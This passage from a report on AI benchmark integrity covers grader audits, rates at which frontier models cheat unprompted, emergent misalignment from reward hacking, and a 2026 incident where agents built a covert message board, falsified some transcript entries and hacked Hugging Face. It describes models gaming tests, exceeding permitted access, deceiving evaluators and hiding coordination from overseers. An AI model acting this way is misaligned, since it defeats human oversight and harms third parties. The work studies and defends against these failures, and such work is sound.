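In a later experiment on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zeng and colleagues compared attacker models of different strength, with and without access to the grader's code. Each model had three attempts at each task. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded before any repairs.

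| Attacker | Grader's code hidden | Grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% | 100% |

Hiding the code protected most tasks from Gemini 3.1 Pro but very few from Claude Opus 5. In Anderson's terms, the factor by which secrecy slows an attacker seems to shrink as the attacker gets better. Keeping a grader private may therefore protect it less with each new generation of models.

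The number of successful attacks also depends on what counts as one. A model told to cheat on a task may solve it instead, and if nobody notices, the audit records a flaw that doesn't exist. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, guarded against this on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix a real software bug and the grader runs tests on the fix. Rajan ran each successful attack alongside the reference fix and counted only the attacks that behaved differently from it.

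Claude Sonnet 4 found passing fixes of this kind for 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. On three more tasks, the only passing "attacks" were the reference fix itself, so the rate would have been 28.6% without the comparison. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks. Rajan showed both models the first lines of the reference fix so that they could avoid it. When he withheld those lines from Sonnet 5.5, its rate fell to 32.0%, and 31% of its passing "attacks" were the reference fix.

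Even a fix that behaves differently may be a legitimate alternative. Sonnet 5.5 produced a difference on a case mentioned in the bug report for only 21.8% of the tasks. The same benchmark could therefore appear 22%, 32% or 58% vulnerable in Rajan's small sample and 100% vulnerable to BenchJack's attack on the harness. Rajan's sample came from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. The percentage means little without a description of the attacker, what it could see and how the auditor confirmed its success.

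Rajan also attacked four benchmarks released in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 made a quick attempt at each task without the grader's code and then tried again with it. It succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science. These rates are much lower than BenchJack's, though a more patient attacker would probably have done better. On the science tasks, an agent with an hour for each attempt failed on all 61 it finished.

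The science graders still had flaws. Rajan damaged the reference solutions' correct outputs in 780 ways, for instance by rescaling numbers or deleting values, and submitted the results. Five of 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong, although none of the attacks had succeeded on those five tasks. An attacker looks for an easy route to a pass and may never notice that a grader is too lenient about the precision of a result. An organiser who wants to find such errors should therefore test the grader with known wrong answers as well as inviting people to attack it.

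### Graders that reject good work

Attackers have even less reason to look for false fails, and these are common. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected correct solutions. Wang and colleagues cite that audit as evidence that wrong solutions can pass, but Rajan points out that OpenAI had found the opposite error.

The best-known guide to both errors is the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. It is used to check whether a task requires the skill it is meant to measure (task validity) and whether a pass means the agent did the task (outcome validity). Zhu's team inspected benchmarks by hand and found that some overestimated performance by up to 100%. The checklist is broader than the Berkeley checklist because it covers badly written tasks as well as insecure graders, but it contains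 less about deliberate attack.

Auditors have since handed much of this inspection to AI models. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models check for contradictions between each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, they found 12 defects that its developers confirmed. One task asked for a list of drugs in chemical notation, but its grader searched for their ordinary names. Several rounds of expert review had missed this. Correcting the defects raised some models' scores and lowered others.

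The 12 defects came from the audit itself, so they don't show how many it missed. Tu and colleagues got a better estimate from BIXBench, a biology benchmark in which experts had independently corrected 17 of 50 tasks. Five models together found 20 of the experts' 24 corrections, and the best single model found 13. The whole audit cost less than $15. The models also reported many possible defects that the experts had not, and a person has to check which are real. Some were, including a reference solution that silently dropped two samples from the data.

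*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to 168 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, and lets the auditing model run code as well as read it. According to Rajan, the audit flagged more than a quarter of the tasks.

A reading audit of this sort is cheap and finds both false passes and false failures. An attack costs more and mostly finds false passes, but a successful one proves that the flaw is real. An evaluator would do well to have the grader read before it is attacked, so that attackers don't spend time on contradictions that a model could have found for a few cents.

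### Are the published scores false?

A forged score does not prove that any published score is false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some of the attacks might be hard for a model to devise. They do cite one clear case, in which the developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' own history.

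Rajan checked 134 public submissions to SWE-bench for signs that weak tests inflate scores. If they do, models should pass vulnerable tasks more often than sound tasks of the same difficulty, and they did, by 28.6 percentage points. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all the tasks the attacking model could pass, honestly or otherwise. Vulnerable tasks seem mostly to be tasks that are easy to pass. When Rajan compared them only with other tasks the attacker could pass, the remaining difference could have been chance (*p* = 0.09), though it became clearer after three runs of the attacker (*p* = 0.014). So weak tests probably raise scores a little, but they don't explain most of the gap.

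Examining the work that passed is more direct. Rajan checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE fixes from five of the highest-scoring models, and 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions required. AI reviewers judged most of the differences harmless or doubtful and confirmed that 12 of the 1,344 fixes (0.9%) were wrong. Four of 142 passes on Terminal-Bench 2 were wrong, even though Rajan had mostly chosen tasks whose tests checked little.

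Another audit, *TestJack*, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined, compared with Rajan's 0.9%. Rajan attributes the gap to differences in the models, the attempts and the rules for confirming a wrong pass. The rules probably matter most, because Rajan's own figure before review, which counted every fix that differed from the reference, was 40%. The two audits may have found similar rates of departure from the reference but used different standards for calling a departure a mistake. No person labelled Rajan's cases, and Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound. For now, the share of wrong passes on this benchmark could be anywhere between 1% and 40%, too wide a range to tell whether the leaderboard can be trusted.

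### Training environments

Auditors have found both actual and possible errors in the tasks and graders that developers use for training. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, trained it on 5,016 records of earlier attempts, selected because they passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of the fixes that differed from the reference. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. Other reviews put that figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. One fix included special handling for the exact case in the test. In another training set, R2E-Gym, the rate was 5.4%, and in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces it was 2.3%.

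Researchers have not settled how much harm it does to train a model on wrong fixes. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment in which training on leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. Even if the effect on skill is small, the effect on behaviour could be larger, since other researchers have found that models that learn to cheat in training can misbehave elsewhere.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a large training run whose developers audited such environments before they started. Many flaws emerged only when increasingly capable models began to pursue the reward, and by the end the developers had made 305 fixes in 114 collections of environments. Several public environments had leaked their answers. One named its hidden tests in its feedback, and two others left the correct solution in files the model could search. In another, 982 tasks lacked the reference programs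 they needed. The flaws that the first audit missed suggest that attacking an environment before release cannot replace watching what models do afterwards.

### What the maintainers changed

The BenchJack paper reports no replies from the maintainers of the ten benchmarks. BenchJack can alternate attacks with repairs, but researchers' repairs help other users only if the maintainers adopt them. Some maintainers have acted on audits. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for a second version in October 2026. Rajan reports that this took 404 hours of engineers' work, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480 tasks. The 23 successful attacks on 100 of the benchmark's tasks came after that repair.

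Terminal-Bench has the best-documented history. Its second version went through human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to exploit it before release, yet within months users had more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined those reports with AI audits and records of earlier runs, and had a maintainer approve every repair. The resulting version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, fixes 28 of the 89 tasks.

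In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the grader disagreed. For instance, one grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instructions did not mention this. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website, and in 29% the task allowed too little memory, time or computing power. After the repairs, some agents' accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points, and some agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. The overall order of the 19 agents stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

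Most of these repairs help honest agents to pass. The attackers had found more problems of the opposite kind. Zeng's models had got false passes on 47 of the 89 tasks, and BenchJack had passed every task it tried. Rajan notes that version 2.1 fixes none of the four wrong passes from the leaderboard. Users complain when a benchmark rejects their good work but not when it gives them a pass they didn't deserve, so a maintainer who waits for reports will hear mostly about false fails. This is a good argument for inviting attacks. The Terminal-Bench maintainers have since adopted an earlier version of Zeng and colleagues' attack-and-repair method to find exploitable tasks.

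### Capability claims and safety decisions

All ten benchmarks in the BenchJack study measure useful skills. None tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or could help someone build a weapon. A false pass on most of them would mislead customers, investors and other researchers, but it would not make a dangerous model look safe.

Developers have also used two of the ten benchmarks in safety decisions. In its system card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI included SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench among its tests of whether the model could help improve AI systems, an ability the company tracks as a possible source of severe harm. In a test of a dangerous ability, wrongly failing a model is a worse error than wrongly passing it, so OpenAI's finding that many hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions matters more here than the Berkeley team's perfect score on the same benchmark.

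The same design mistakes can affect tests of safeguards as well as tests of capabilities. If the agent can write to the file that records the result, it could get past the safeguard and then record that the safeguard had worked. Code execution in the grader is dangerous whatever the benchmark measures, because the agent may gain access to the machine outside its sandbox. It could do as much damage during a harmless coding test as during a test of hacking skills, and the evaluator would probably be watching the coding test less closely.

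## Do models attack their graders without being invited?

The attackers in the benchmark audits had been told to cheat. The flaws they found matter more if models also exploit them without being asked. Several evaluators have measured how often this happens, and the rates range from less than 1% to more than 50%, depending on the model, the test and what the evaluator counts as cheating.

### How often models cheat

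METR published some of the first systematic counts in June 2025, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. This fits a later finding by Zeng and colleagues that most invited attackers did much better once they could read the grader's code.

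Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search CAISI's past transcripts for cases where a model passed by cheating. Solution contamination, where the model obtains the answer, appeared in 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Grader gaming appeared in another 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified and in 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw and still received credit. All four figures are lower bounds. The highest came from a grader that could not distinguish a crash from a real exploit, so grader quality probably affects the rate a good deal.

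AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts both attempted and successful cheating, which it defines as taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Five models worked on cyber tasks in which they had to find a *flag*, a hidden string of characters that proves they broke into a system. Nobody prompted them to cheat. An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run. AISI's researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating found by hand, but they still treat its counts as lower bounds.

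All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs. With that many runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the gaps among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and suspects that training details matter more.

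Many of these attempts, such as searching the web for a solution, did not target the evaluation infrastructure. But some models probed the evaluation software for the answer or attacked the machine they were running on. One test was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. During that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

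When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not much more useful for detecting cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

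The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It tests 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks and reports how often each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A December 2026 report by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

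Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is bad behaviour but a different problem from forging a score. AISI and Gray Swan also used different definitions, tasks and detection methods, so the drop from 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI to 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra at Gray Swan is weak evidence of progress, although OpenAI's newer models may well cheat less.

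An AI judge usually does the counting, and its mistakes also affect the count. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids using a judge by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can record when a model takes one. This complements an invited attack, which tests whether a shortcut exists, by measuring how often a model takes one when it has the chance.

Models seem most likely to cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models on a simple sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and rules. When the task was impossible, the models often hacked the tests, even where the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

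### One model's score, calculated three ways

Even modest cheating can make a result hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate varied very widely depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

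| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of the three treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be untrue. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a few runs can change the result a lot.

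METR did not regard any of these numbers as robust. The cheating had made its test nearly useless for the safety question of whether the model could fully automate AI research. METR still concluded that the model could not, but it based this on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

METR also found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this meant OpenAI would probably have noticed worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. By this argument, a cheating rate below 1% could mean that a developer has trained its model not to cheat, or that the model recognises when it is being tested. An evaluator would need evidence from outside the test to tell which.

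### What models learn from cheating

A model that learns to cheat during training may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks whose graders they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point, it began to show more bad behaviour in tests, such as deception and cooperation with malicious users, though the training had never rewarded this. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

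Further safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It kept cheating, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The researchers suggest that the model no longer associated cheating with being a bad actor in general.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had given the model knowledge of cheating and chosen tasks where cheating would be rewarded. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 with a similar result.

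Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that then saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

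Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen one earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The starting rate of 33% may be high because Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which a model could take as permission. The comparisons between groups are more informative because Vaid varied what the agents saw.

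### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the evaluation they were taking and, in the process, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two accounts of the incident appeared on the same day in August. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave theirs in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

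The behaviour began in training. According to the OpenAI technical report, on 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files it could not download. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on the same service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

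The warnings became more serious on 26 June, when agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator-level control of the package service. A security alert the next day led staff to the test and the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the message board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

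The agents had a new board by the next day. In each ExploitGym task, a model must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with some of its usual safeguards turned off, to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them joined the new board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 90% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 10% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

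Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, though such tasks made up only 22% of the total (198 of 898). ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If that applied to all 898 tasks, at least 269 would be impossible to solve as intended, which is more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had passed some of the impossible tasks by another route.

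Within hours, agents on the board had found another route by working out the correct flags from public material about the benchmark. OpenAI's grader would have accepted these flags, since it did not check how an agent obtained them. But the task instructions warned that an agent would fail if it used anything other than the intended flaw. Agents had also read the benchmark's paper and public code, which describe a second check on how the agent obtained the flag, and they concluded that the grader would read their transcripts and reject their answers.

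The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues sort the agents' plans into three groups: replacing the target with an easier one, falsifying the record of their own work, and interfering with the grading. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that could benefit only the group, such as collecting information about what the grader did after an agent had finished. By 13 July, none had found a general way to fool the grader.

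The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there that could show how the grader worked. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

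OpenAI describes this as a failed case of *metagaming*, in which a model tries to get a higher score by reasoning about how its evaluators will score it. The agents' efforts did not improve their scores, and they would have done better to submit the flags they had on the first day.

### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts agree on the main events but differ in emphasis. OpenAI presents the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, although it also describes the agents' reasoning about the grader. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about how the grader worked than about stealing answers, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The difference affects what an evaluator should protect, because hiding the answers would have reduced the temptation if the agents wanted answers, but secrecy about the grader may have given them a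 reason to go looking if they wanted to know how it worked.

The accounts also differ on whether agents altered any records. The OpenAI technical report says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests that were easy to recognise, and they could not rule out subtler ones. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different record from the transcripts it gave the investigators. But incident investigators usually have to rely on transcripts, so a 7% rate of tampering is a problem whether or not it affected a score.

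OpenAI gives more attention to dissent, quoting agents that called the attack unethical and left, and others that objected to particular tactics. These objectors were a small minority and did not stop the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it, though many recognised that it was outside the scope of their task.

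The biggest difference is over how unusual the incident was. OpenAI's technical report calls it a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the same report documents message boards and break-in attempts from early May. OpenAI's later review found that infrastructure probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one training task, an agent gained access to a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward. The July attack may have been exceptional in scale, but OpenAI had been rewarding some of the behaviour behind it.

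Neither account is fully independent. OpenAI was investigating itself, and Wijk and colleagues delegated much of their analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They did this because they had six days on site and far more text than three people could read. They report that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

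### Incidents at AISI, Irregular and Anthropic

Outside evaluators also had failures that summer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

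These agents were trying to solve the task rather than deceive the grader, and they did not break out of the sandbox. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that the test would resemble a real attack. Nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do online. In some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

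The failure at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, was simpler. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the test. Models from other labs were involved in related incidents in the same environment.

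*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had accessed the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Together with the AISI and Irregular cases, this makes it hard to attribute the summer's incidents to one developer's training or one badly designed benchmark.

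### What an invited attack would have caught

An invited attack on OpenAI's ExploitGym grader would almost certainly have found its main flaw. The agents worked out the flags within hours, and a skilled attacker who tried submitting them would have seen the grader accept them. OpenAI could then have added the missing check. This would have made the scores more accurate, but it might not have prevented the incident, because the agents already behaved as if the check existed. They looked for more elaborate ways around the grader because they believed it was stricter than it was.

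OpenAI could have found the unsolved tasks without any attack by listing every task that no model had ever passed and asking experts whether each was possible. The company could also have given agents a way to report a broken task and stop without penalty. An attacker whose job is to find false passes has little reason to look for tasks that nobody can pass, yet such tasks seem to have contributed more to the incident than the flaw in the grader did.

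The sandbox is a harder case. OpenAI says it tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service the sandbox relied on. An exercise limited to the sandbox could easily have missed those flaws. One that included the supporting services would have had a better chance of finding them, especially if it used several agents at once, since a lone attacker would have no reason to look for a way to send messages. Even then, few exercises could match tens of thousands of agents working for days. As in Anderson's example of the system with a million bugs, the defender can find many flaws and still miss the one the attacker uses.

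Almost any test of the sandbox would have revealed the internet connection at Irregular, but would have found nothing wrong at AISI, where the connection was intentional. Someone had to ask whether a more capable model should still have it. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough.

An invited attack can also test whether anyone would notice a real one. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. A mock attack during an ordinary evaluation run would have revealed this. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

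It is less clear that an exercise would have changed what happened on 27 June, because staff had already found the message board and let the run continue. An organiser could test that decision by letting a mock attack continue until someone on duty stops the run, and recording how long it takes. In Washington's voting trial, officials were slow to notice even an attack they had invited.

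## Does attacking and repairing a grader make it reliable?

An attack on a grader makes it more reliable only if the owner repairs the flaw the attack exposes and no other route to a false pass remains. The online audit *Every benchmark is broken* reports that the developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had an AI agent try to cheat on each task before release, and that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each one. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) says the agent made a single attempt and a person then reviewed the transcript.

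Later attackers still found many flaws. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports false passes on 14 of the 89 tasks, while Zhong's team counted 13 and Zeng and colleagues counted 47. The three papers come from overlapping teams and all report 3,632 successful attacks by the same three models, so they probably counted tasks differently. By these counts, between 15% and 53% of the tasks are exploitable.

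The later attackers had the advantage of many attempts and newer models. Bercovich and colleagues made more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks, over 20 per task. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after the review, flagged 15 tasks in the online audit as having weak tests. The auditor judged two of these to be false alarms and could not assess three others. In one of the remaining ten, a model had to recover lost files, but it could read a folder containing copies, and the grader checked only the files' contents.

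### How an attack-and-repair loop works

Researchers have since automated both the attack and the repair, a process they call *hardening*. Zhong and colleagues published one such loop in June 2026. One AI model, the attacker, tries to pass a task without doing it. If it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, studies the attack and changes the grader to reject it. A third, the solver, then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes. The next attack targets the changed grader. The attacker gets up to three tries per round, and if all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust.

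In the spreadsheet test, the attacker might first overwrite column H, and the fixer would move the correct amounts out of the workbook. The attacker might then find that the program counts an empty cell as a match. If the fixer responded by requiring exact agreement to the last decimal place, an honest solver who rounded to the nearest cent would fail, so the loop would discard the change and have the fixer try again.

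People who repair graders need the same check. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) advises them to rerun the normal solution after every fix, because a fix can make a task impossible.

Zhong and colleagues tested their loop on KernelBench, where a model writes a program for a graphics chip and is scored on the program's speed relative to a reference program. Gemini 3 Flash both attacked and repaired the grader, and it could read the grader's code. The researchers then tested the repaired grader with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the code. It tried 15 kinds of attack that others had published, looked for attacks of its own, and also attempted the task honestly. The table shows the share of its submissions that passed on one task.

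| Version of the grader | Published attacks | New attacks | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the final round of repairs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, with two checks relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The repaired grader stopped every attack by rejecting everything. Along with the attacks, the fixer had blocked the standard way of loading a custom program, which the task's instructions demonstrate. The loop didn't detect this because the researchers, to save time, had replaced the live solver with a fixed reference solution that never used that method. Another call to the fixer relaxed the two checks responsible.

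Relaxing the checks did not always work so well. The fifth-round grader also rejected all new attacks and all honest work. When its checks were relaxed enough for it to accept honest work again, it let through 61% of the new attacks too. An attack success rate therefore means little without the share of honest solutions that still pass.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a live solver tested every repair, the gains were smaller. Published attacks passed in 39% of attempts after hardening, down from 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks passed in 17%, down from 39%. Honest solutions passed in 65%, down from 76%. In one task, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This stopped attackers from faking a result but also failed solvers who used a legitimate, slightly different method.

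KernelBench was probably easier to harden because its tasks share one grader, so a repair found on one task can protect all of them. The final grader for the task in the table contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, and Bercovich and colleagues found that the attacks were specific to each task, which makes them harder to patch.

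### Repairs by a weaker model

Evaluators often have to prepare a test with the models they have and then use that test on a stronger one. Zeng and colleagues studied this in October 2026 by hardening graders with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, and attacking them with stronger models.

They also changed the method by moving each grader into its own sandbox before the first attack. The harness copied across only the files the task asked for. In the spreadsheet test, it would copy only column D. The fixer could change the list of copied files as well as the grader.

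Each repair then had to pass three checks. A reviewing model judged whether the repair changed what the task required, the harness reran stored honest solutions, and a solver that had seen neither the grader nor the reference solution attempted the task from scratch. The last check caught errors that the others missed. In a task that asked for an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions passed after one repair, but a new solver's program failed because the harness no longer copied a file the program needed. The loop rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file to the list of files to copy.

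The table shows the share of attempts that passed on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, before hardening and after up to 15 rounds.

| Model | Honest attempts | Attacks, grader's code hidden | Attacks, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |

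A weaker model's repairs clearly gave some protection against stronger models, with little harm to honest work. But Claude Opus 5 still got a false pass on 73 of the 102 tasks when it had three attempts at each and could see the code. The results were weaker on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. Opus 5's attacks there still passed in 35% of attempts without the code and 74% with it, and the pass rate for honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

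Moving the grader accounted for much of the protection against attackers who could not see the code. It cut Opus 5's success rate without the code from 69.9% to 30.1% before the loop made any repairs. It barely affected Opus 5 when it could see the code, and the model still succeeded in 96.1% of attempts. Repairs reduced that rate to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Anderson's model of software testing predicts this sort of slowdown, because the flaws that are easiest to find are removed first.

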